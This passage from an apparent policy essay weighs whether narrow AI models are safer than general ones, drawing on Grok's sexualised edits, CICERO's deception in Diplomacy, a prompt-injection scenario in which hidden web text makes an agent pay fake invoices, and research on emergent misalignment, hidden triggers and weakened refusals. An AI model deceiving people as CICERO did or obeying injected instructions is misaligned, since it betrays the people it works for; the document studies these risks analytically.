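The maker of a general image generator can comply by filtering requests, training the model to refuse, checking its output and responding to abuse reports, but the maker of a pure undressing app can't comply without giving up the product. C(general) − C(narrow) is therefore strongly negative for this pair, as it should be. The ban also carries the AI Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Such a fine matters to a large company, but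 much less to an anonymous operator outside Europe who can reopen under another name.

The ban also forbids deployers to use a system for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a private capacity. A pupil who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate would instead fall under national criminal law.

### Grok

In early January 2026, Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did the same thing on a very large scale. Grok is built into the social network X, where users found they could reply to a woman's photograph, tell Grok to put her in a bikini or less, and have it post the result in the same thread. Regulators in Europe, India and Australia opened investigations, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site that uses a language model to write its articles.

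The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It couldn't see the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people who hadn't agreed, but even a small fraction of three million would be a lot of images.

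Grok's breadth added little new ability. In 2019, DeepNude could already turn a photo of a colleague into a fake nude, and by 2023 dozens of websites offered the same service. Grok accepts instructions in ordinary language, so users could make more varied requests, such as for particular poses or outfits.

Access became easier. A user of X didn't have to find a disreputable website and trust it with a credit card. The photographs were already on X, and so was an audience, which often included the victim. This easier access came from the social network and would have been much the same if X had built in a narrow image editor. Breadth probably mattered indirectly. No major platform would add a button just for undressing people, but a general image editor has many innocent uses, so X added one.

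The system was also easier to correct because a single company ran it. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and within another week it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. It should have done so before launch, and such blocks are rarely complete. But xAI could change the product for everybody at once, which nobody can do for copies of a small program on thousands of private computers.

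The episode added to the pressure for the EU ban, but the ban would cover only part of what happened. Its text applies to realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity and expressly excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. Grok made many unwanted pictures of real women in opaque bikinis, which would usually fall outside the ban.

### Variety and severity

The drug program and the undressing apps suggest that Bengio was right about the number of different harms a specialised model can do, but not about how bad each one can be. A rough way to write down the expected harm from misuse is

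expected harm = sum over all kinds of misuse of (attempts × chance of success × damage per success)

Making a tool narrow removes most of the ways it can be misused. It doesn't reduce the risk from those that remain, and may increase that risk if the specialised tool is better at its task.

Suppose people can misuse a general model in twenty ways. Nineteen of these each cause 1 unit of expected harm a year, and the other causes 100, for a total of 119. If two equally narrow tools can each be misused in only one of these ways, the one with a lesser misuse reduces the harm by 99%, while the one with the worst misuse reduces it by 16%.

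The cases differ in which part of the formula is large. For the drug program, the damage per success could be enormous, but few people would try and they would probably fail in the laboratory. An undressing app does less damage each time, although it can be devastating for the victim, and almost every attempt succeeds. Grok mainly raised the number of attempts. A language model that helps a beginner run a biology tool raises the beginner's chance of success, even though the tool is still just as narrow.

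These examples show that a law can't use breadth as a stand-in for danger, although general models can also have specific dangerous skills, such as hacking. Perkins's shellfish sorter deserves light regulation because the worst result of misusing it would be mislabelled clams. A model that predicts how a virus might escape the immune system is just as specialised, but it needs more scrutiny than most chatbots.

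## Meta's Diplomacy player and the agents built from narrow parts

Meta built CICERO in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. It can't do anything else, as The Decoder notes, but it plans, negotiates with people and sometimes misleads them. A drug-discovery program or an undressing app does harm when a person misuses it, whereas CICERO pursues a goal without anyone directing its moves. That makes it a good test of whether narrowness reduces the risks of systems that act on their own.

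Diplomacy's seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. An attack usually fails if the defending unit has equal support, so players need allies, but no agreement is binding.

### How CICERO chose its moves and its words

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes two main parts of Meta's player, a planner that chooses the moves and a language model that writes the messages. The planner was narrow from the start, because Meta trained it on human games and through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. The language model started as a fairly small model trained on internet text and became narrow when Meta fine-tuned it on messages from about 40,000 human games.

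During each turn, CICERO worked roughly like this:

1. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose moves for CICERO and moves that it would like the other player in the conversation to make. Meta calls this combination an "intent".
3. The language model drafted messages to fit the intent.
4. Filters removed drafts that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would weaken CICERO's position.
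5. The planner updated the intent after every message, and at the end of the turn CICERO played its latest plan.

To predict a player, the planner assumed that people want to win but also have habits:

probability of a move ∝ h × exp(v / λ)

Here h is how often people would make the move after the same conversation, v is the move's expected value, and λ sets how much habit matters. Suppose two players have agreed on peace, people in that position attack 10% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.2 more than keeping the agreement. The predicted chance of an attack is 12% with λ = 1 and 45% with λ = 0.1.

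CICERO chose its own move to maximize v + λ ln(h), with λ at only 0.003. In the same example, habit counts against attacking by 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 0.007, while the attack gains 0.2, so CICERO attacks. Its earlier messages constrained its moves very little.

Meta tried to make CICERO's messages honest. It trained a second model only on situations where players seemed to be telling the truth, and used that model to help teach the language model to match messages to plans. During play, the language model received the moves that CICERO actually planned for that turn. But one of the filters removed messages that would reveal a plan to its victim, so CICERO could keep quiet about an attack.

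### Results against people

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta didn't tell the players in advance that they faced an AI, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

CICERO's messages seem to have contributed little to its wins. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games in which copies of CICERO played each other with different kinds of messages. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the best form of communication added 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

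They also ran 24 games with people who knew that a bot was playing, and CICERO won 20 of them. Its planner was better than nearly everyone at the game, but its language model was a mediocre negotiator and less persuasive than people. When CICERO suggested a move that a human player hadn't planned, the player adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other humans.

### Did it lie?

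Meta's researchers said that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, a definition that doesn't require a program to have beliefs of its own.

In their main example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, promised England that it would help defend the North Sea, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, CICERO's computers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

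Meta says that CICERO changed its plans. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO might not follow through on what it had discussed, but that "it does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, said there that it lied only by accident. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plans can't explain the North Sea case, because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that the plan could technically have changed before every message, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception.

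Some false promises may have been errors. In a test of 126 game situations, experts judged that about 7% of the language model's drafts contradicted CICERO's plan. In another small test, the filter for such contradictions caught 65% of them and removed 24% of all messages. At those rates, roughly 3% of the messages that got through would have contradicted the plan, or around four of the roughly 132 messages CICERO sent per game. The girlfriend excuse also looks more like imitation of human players than strategy, since the planner dealt only with moves on the board.

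England was misled whichever explanation is right. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that honesty is a property of a whole system, and that many honest components can still add up to deceptive actions. This fits CICERO well, because Meta tied CICERO's messages to the current plan but left the planner almost free to drop that plan as soon as a better one appeared.

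Still, CICERO was no worse at keeping its commitments than the people it played. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to detect broken commitments, and it flagged 0.76% of CICERO's messages to humans and 1.5% of messages between humans. Only about half of the flags were correct, so the comparison is reliable only if the software made similar mistakes for both groups. CICERO's low rate may also partly reflect a lack of skill. Adam Lerer of the CICERO team said it "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", which was one reason the team gave up on using deception. A planner that could calculate that cost might lie less often and more effectively.

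### How much the closed game contained

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and his co-authors, lists several ways to make an agent less dangerous. A developer can restrict the agent's knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, make it plan only over a short period, or have another AI check what it does.

CICERO had some version of each. It knew one game, it considered the effect of its messages only for the current turn, and filters checked what it wrote. None of this prevented it from misleading people. The harm stayed small because of the limit on its actions. CICERO could only move pieces and send messages on one website, so a betrayed player lost some territory in a board game. (The players also spent hours negotiating with a machine without knowing it. Meta told them afterwards and asked for permission to publish their games.)

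The rules of Diplomacy limited the agent's moves to legal orders, but its messages could be about anything. Its girlfriend excuse, for example, was a false statement about the world outside the game. An agent that can write freely to people can affect much more than its task.

The method behind CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy player, is easier to reuse than the finished program. A commenter quoted in *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that deception in such a limited setting doesn't carry over even to other versions of Diplomacy, let alone to real life, and this is a fair description of the program itself. But *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) concludes that CICERO's way of writing messages to suit a plan, while filtering out those that reveal hostile intentions, applies directly to other text conversations. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level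 play in the game of Diplomacy*, acknowledged that someone could use the technology to defraud a person of money. Meta nevertheless published the code and models, and hoped that similar agents would one day negotiate on people's behalf.

Someone who wants a deceptive negotiator today may not need CICERO's method either. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a setup that lets any large language model play the full game without the specialised training CICERO required.

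### Four combinations

Breadth and action can occur separately:

| | Only answers | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Program that finds lesions on breast ultrasounds | CICERO |
| General | Scientist AI (a proposal) | General language model that can browse, run code and send email |

CICERO, which plays a game with fixed rules, and self-driving cars, which operate on public roads, are both autonomous without having broad skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggested that autonomy requires broad skills, but if it did, the top right cell would be nearly empty. Their suggestion is more plausible for open-ended work such as running a business, where nobody can list the necessary skills in advance.

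The bottom left cell is the hardest to find an example for. Ordinary chatbots without tools come close, but developers train them to pursue goals such as pleasing the user. Bengio's goal-free Scientist AI would have one component that proposes explanations for observations and another that uses those explanations to answer questions. Its answers would always be probabilities, such as the chance that a drug will lower blood pressure given the available data.

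Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program, which prefers winning to losing. A standard classifier has no such preference because its training rewards only accurate probabilities. Every question put to Scientist AI has one correct probability, so the system can't choose among answers based on their effects. In practice, a neural network can only approximate that probability, and Bengio and colleagues consider the resulting errors an important unsolved problem.

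The paper also explains how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would write a program that queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats the process. As a defence, the paper proposes that Scientist AI estimate the probability that an answer will lead to harm and withhold the answer if the probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues say this defence needs to be backed by law, because technical measures alone can't remove the risk.

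In July 2026 a team led by Bengio published a mathematical safety case for such a predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design, summarises the case. Even a perfect guarantee that the predictor has no goals would not cover what other people build around it.

### Do tools stay tools?

This dispute goes back to at least 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, published that year, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about superintelligent agents were neglecting a safer option, "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A far more powerful tool could likewise work out which action would best achieve some aim, explain the likely consequences and list alternatives,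 so that a person could look for problems before acting.

Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. First, a tool is slower because it waits for a person at every step. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent, unlike a pure tool, can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem.

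Suppose a task has 50 steps, each of which takes a machine two seconds to do and a person one minute to check. An agent working alone finishes the task in 100 seconds. With a person checking every step, it takes almost 52 minutes. But if only one step can do lasting damage and a person checks just that one, the task takes 160 seconds. Most of the commercial pressure is against checking every step, and a company can stop doing that while still requiring approval for a few important actions.

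The market has mostly developed as Branwen predicted. Chatbots that could once only answer questions now have web browsers, code tools and access to email, and Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on building general agents. Tools remain in use where somebody has to take responsibility for the decision, as a radiologist does with a scan. Karnofsky was right that useful tools of this kind are possible, but developers can still build agents as well.

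Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many separate services, each with a limited task, budget and running time, could together supply very general ability without a single general agent. Some would develop new services when people needed them. To find a new medicine, one service might search the literature, another design molecules and a third plan trials, with people choosing between the options at each stage. Drexler accepted that some services would be agents, as long as their tasks were bounded.

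CICERO is a small example of what could go wrong with Drexler's plan. Its planner couldn't write a sentence and its language model had no goals of its own, so neither could have won an ally's trust and then betrayed it without the other. The plan's safety therefore depends on who controls the connections between services, and on whether people actually make the choices it leaves to them.

### Small models inside larger agents

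Companies have a commercial reason to build agents from specialised parts. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that most of an agent's requests to a language model are for repetitive tasks, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. They said a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as a very large one. After examining three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the requests.

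One proposal is to record the requests an agent sends to its large model, sort them by type and fine-tune a small model for each common type. If 60% of the requests move to models that cost a twentieth as much, and all requests originally cost the same, the total bill falls by 57%, which makes the switch attractive even without regulation.

The agent still does the same tasks with the same access to email and files, and the large model handles whatever the small ones can't. A regulator that counted models would see a shift toward narrow ones, even though the product was as general and autonomous as before.

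By 2026, products and experiments already combined language models with more specialised parts. Examples include 01.AI's business software, the UpDoc insulin app and the biology agents that Lee, Worland and colleagues tested. UpDoc is the most cautious of these designs because its language model doesn't set the dose. None of them fits Drexler's picture completely, since a general model usually interprets requests, at least in part.

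### Three harmless parts

Suppose a company builds an agent from three parts to order office supplies. A searcher reads web pages and returns prices. A code writer produces short programs that compare offers and fill in orders. A payment tool sends money to an account number. The searcher can't spend anything, the code writer only produces text, and the payment tool does nothing until it receives an instruction.

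Now connect them so that the output of each goes straight to the next. The agent reads 2,000 pages a day, and one page in 1,000 contains hidden text telling it to pay a fake invoice. If the agent obeys such text 10% of the time, it attempts 0.2 fraudulent payments a day, or one every five days. What that costs depends on the payment tool's permissions:

| The payment tool may pay | Expected loss per day |
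|---|---|
| Only suppliers on an approved list | €0 |
| Anyone, up to €500 per payment | €100 |
| Anyone, up to €10,000 per payment | €2,000 |

The table assumes that every fake invoice is for the maximum amount and that the fraudster isn't on the approved list. The three parts are equally narrow in every row. If the company replaces the searcher and the code writer with one general model that is fooled half as often, the loss in the last row drops to €1,000. That is still ten times the loss in the row above, where the original narrow parts have a lower spending limit.

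Breadth and skill matter again if the permissions have gaps. The €0 in the first row holds only if the code writer's programs can't change the list of suppliers. If the programs run under an account that can edit the list, a more capable code writer is more likely to discover this, and incidents with general agents suggest this is a realistic worry. The company should therefore enforce the limit in the payment system, where none of the agent's parts can change it.

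A law applied to each part separately would miss most of this risk. None of the three parts would need to be a general-purpose model, and buying stationery isn't a high-risk use in the EU. China's agent policy comes closer to covering the risk because it addresses which decisions an agent may make alone. Autonomy is one of the three properties in Aguirre's proposal, so the assembled agent could fall into a higher tier than any of its parts if the regulator assesses the whole system rather than the models inside it.

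## Experiments in making a general model narrow

Most specialised products, and many of the narrow parts inside agents, are general models fine-tuned for one task. A fine-tuned model could be less safe than the original if it keeps the original's other abilities but its training to refuse harmful requests has weakened. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models on narrow data, trying to remove knowledge from them, leaving a subject out of their training, and removing parts of the network.

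### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer in the training data contained a security hole that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards the model wrote bad code, and it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer here is roughly one that shows malice or promotes something harmful.

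Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, reuse the original data and describe its two control sets:

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with undisclosed security holes | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Sound code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

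The secure set shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the problem. The educational set contains the same flawed answers as the insecure set, so the flaws aren't enough either. These two sets differ in what the answers imply about the assistant. In the educational set it is helping a teacher, while in the insecure set it is slipping broken code to a user who trusts it. Betley and colleagues suspected that the model had picked up the malice implied by the insecure answers.

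Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on the educational control set could also give misaligned answers. When they trained the newer GPT-4.1 on that set and worded their test questions like the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the same conditions, and the rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

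The size of the original effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. On eight questions the team picked because they showed interesting behaviour, 20% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the better estimate of how such a model generally behaves, though even that rate would be unacceptable in a product.

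The training data were deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't show that specialisation itself makes a model misaligned. The model trained on secure code was just as specialised and stayed aligned. The result mainly shows a risk for companies that fine-tune on data they haven't checked.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per field, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions didn't. One model fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed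 money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a company is less likely to notice them.

To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, 2.1 million in this case. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

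To explain this, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that a model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of people, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen anything that makes bad answers more likely, including the imitation of a nasty character, which comes with views on everything else too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text that could have produced them. The search kept turning up stories about villains and domination.

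If this explanation is right, the problem arises only when narrow training starts from a broad model, and a system trained narrowly from the start should be immune. Perkins's shellfish sorter was not trained on text about villains, so bad examples could make it worse at sorting shellfish but couldn't make it produce opinions about Nazis.

Some broad models are more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. This is somewhat reassuring for the many specialised products that use small models, but all 12 models did significantly worse on the same alignment test after training on reckless medical advice. Some of that decline is unsurprising, because the test asks about harm and safety, and the medical advice was wrong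 about both.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts where the damage will appear. A company could in principle use such predictions to decide which subjects to test first.

### Remedies, and what they can hide

A small amount of further training appeared to reverse the misalignment in one experiment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced them to 0.5%.

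*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found an almost immediate recovery at first, but its good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A fast recovery may therefore partly reflect something as superficial as answer length, though this doesn't show that OpenAI's result has the same flaw.

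Stopping training early may work better than repairing the model afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and found that most models learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, an earlier copy was still aligned and had learned at least 90% of the task. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't offer such copies, so for GPT-4o they reduced the size of each training step instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. With the reckless medical advice, no copy that had learned 90% of the task was still aligned.

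Mixing ordinary data into training as a remedy for misalignment can also make the problem harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the model was instructed to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3%. They trained another model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

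Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing the data. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the Python instruction. That is still several times its rate without the instruction, but most developers would probably accept it.

These hidden triggers matter more for a specialised product than for a general one. The model trained on the mixture would pass a safety test made of everyday questions. But a coding assistant's conversations mostly resemble its training data, and the misalignment remains in conversations like these. The company should therefore test the assistant on harmful and ambiguous requests like those its users might make, in the format the product uses.

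### When the data are harmless

Most companies don't train on sabotaged code. A hospital supplier, for example, trains its model on medical questions with correct answers. This raises a different worry, that the model may become more willing to help with harmful requests the original would have refused.

After pre-training, developers usually teach a general model to refuse harmful requests, but this training is fairly shallow. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeTune* that later fine-tuning for medicine, law or programming can partly overwrite it, even if none of the training examples are harmful. They add that researchers disagree about whether refusal occupies a separate part of the network that a company could protect while changing the rest.

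Medical models provide much of the evidence. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two of them with the general models they came from, over conversations of three turns. A higher score is safer:

| Size | General model (Qwen3) | Medical version (II-Medical) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion parameters | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The medical versions did worse on safety in their own field, where a buyer would expect them to be better. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in responses to harmful requests outside medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions, a small Llama model complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests on three standard tests. With a modified fine-tuning method, the model refused more of these requests but was slightly less accurate on the medical questions.

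Specializing a model doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from as controllers for a health-care robot. Three medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their originals. UltraMedical was consistently safer, apparently because of something its developers did, although the comparison doesn't show what.

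Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council doubt that harmless fine-tuning has a consistent effect on safety. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), they fine-tuned four small models on five harmless data sets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then improved. By the end, only the smallest model gave more harmful answers on average than before. The two largest were about as safe as when they started, and the other had become safer.

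Some of the measured harm was also grader error. Models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter sometimes did the same for harmful questions. The automated grader marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no usable help. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), which tested harmless fine-tuning in several languages, similarly notes that an answer flagged by a grader isn't necessarily useful for causing harm.

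Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's safeguards, but how much depends on the model, the data, the length of training and who does the grading. A company that adapts a general model can't assume the adapted version will refuse the same requests as the original, and a version that has stopped refusing still has the original's knowledge.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning is meant to remove some of a model's knowledge. A developer continues training a finished model so that it does badly on a "forget" set, such as texts about dangerous viruses, but still does as well as before on a "retain" set of everything else. A method that worked reliably would turn general models into narrow ones cheaply, but only if the developer could specify what the model should forget, which is easier for virology than for deception.

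Unlearning methods so far mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of data, even data on unrelated subjects, quickly restores supposedly forgotten knowledge. In this respect unlearning is little better than training a model to refuse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had appeared to remove, and says that researchers still don't understand well why this happens.

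Retraining mainly threatens models that people can download. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, users can't retrain it and have to rely on clever prompts, which sometimes recover the knowledge too. Unlearning can therefore help as one of several safeguards for a hosted product, but regulators shouldn't accept it as proof that an ability is gone.

### Leaving a subject out of the training

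A developer can also keep the knowledge out of a model's training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design, but the team removed text related to biological threats from the data before training some of them.

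The filter had up to two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training data.
2. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which were really about dangerous biology.

The team also tried using the blocklist alone and removing everything it caught. This cruder method removes more of the dangerous text, but also a lot of harmless biology. Even the two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

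They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons. A model can beat chance on such tests without knowing the facts. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing among four options would get 25%. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also tested each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

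The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after training to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two methods have different weaknesses:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles | Knowledge stays absent | Knowledge soon returns |
| Retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant biology | Resists well | Fails much earlier |
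| The answer is in a text given with the question | Model uses it | Model mostly fails to use it |
| Retraining, then supplying the text | Fails | Fails |

The most important result is in the second row, where filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as the best methods applied after training. Those methods seem to change a model's behavior but little of what it has learned, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

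The attack was still small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or around $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can do this could easily continue for longer. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the public test questions and related texts cost over $200,000 to produce. But it isn't clear how much data an attacker needs. The models are also small and far from the best of their size, and knowing facts about pathogens falls far short of being able to make a weapon.

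Filtering training data may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words or parts of words from the training data. This reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and the largest filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered model in medicine.

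### What filtering can't do

The third row of the table describes the main gap, which is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model answered them poorly from memory but well when given the abstract, because it could still read and reason. A review of safety methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise warns that a model with a search tool can find information its developers left out.

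This is less serious than it sounds for a chatbot, because anyone who can find the right paper could also read it. The worry is greater for an agent that finds, compares and applies dozens of papers by itself, which a beginner couldn't easily do. A company that runs its own model could also benefit from this gap by leaving virology out of the model and connecting a virology database only for verified researchers.

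Filtering also works better on knowledge than on character. Other teams have removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because helping with a pathogen requires precise facts found in a small number of documents, while rudeness or compliance requires no particular facts. If their guess is right, deleting stories about villains would not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment.

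Developers seem to be behind the research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters aimed at particular harms for later. In 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

The experiment supports the idea behind narrowness by training, which is that abilities a model never learned are the hardest to bring back. But the filtered model is still general. It can discuss history, physics and ordinary commerce, and a law based on the range of tasks a model can do would treat it the same as the unfiltered one. Its developers got much of the safety benefit people hope for from narrow models while giving up one small subject. If this works for larger models too, a rule requiring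 filtering would reduce biological misuse and take much less away from users than a rule that pushed developers toward single-purpose models.

### Why broad training can help a narrow skill

Filtering keeps most of a model's breadth, but building a truly narrow model means giving up that breadth. The puzzle experiment by Michaud and colleagues suggests why this can fail. Their networks learned a hard puzzle about 16 positions in a string only when they were also trained on easy puzzles about four positions each.

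The network isn't told which of the string's 64 positions matter. There are 635,376 ways to pick four of them, but about 490 trillion ways to pick 16. A network doesn't try the combinations one at a time, but the numbers give an idea of how well hidden the pattern is. Once the network has solved the four easy puzzles, it only has to combine their four results, each of them odd or even.

Networks with two hidden layers also learned the hard puzzle more often than those with one (27 of 40, compared with 19 of 40), and much faster. This fits the idea that an early layer solves the easy puzzles and a later one combines them.

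It is not yet known how often real skills are built this way. Writing a legal argument presumably depends on ordinary language and some knowledge of how people behave, so a model trained only on contracts might never get good at it. Removing biological-threat text, by contrast, didn't noticeably hurt other subjects, probably because few other skills depend on it. A developer can more safely leave out a subject like that than one that many other skills build on.

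### Cutting a network down

If a developer has to start broad, it could train a general model and then prune it, removing everything the product doesn't need. Pruning would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then tried to keep the networks' skill at one family and delete their skill at the other. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family and briefly retrained the network on it. In many networks, some skill at the second family survived because the same neurons served both. The degree of overlap depended largely on the random numbers used to start training.

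A different kind of training separated them. The researchers continued training on the puzzles they wanted to keep, but added a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total = error + λ × (sum over neurons of the size of each neuron's connections)

The size of a neuron's connections is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a neuron with connections of 3 and 4 adds 5λ to the total that training tries to minimize. If a neuron contributes nothing to the wanted puzzles, its connections only increase the total, so training shrinks them toward zero. In the paper's detailed example, the network could then lose more neurons without harm, and no amount of pruning with brief retraining brought back the unwanted skill.

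The next tests were closer to real products and compared pruning with distilling a large model into a small one. In one test, the large network recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and the small network only had to recognise even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning reached 97% with fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and it was the only approach that reliably did so with fewer than 25 neurons in the hidden layers.

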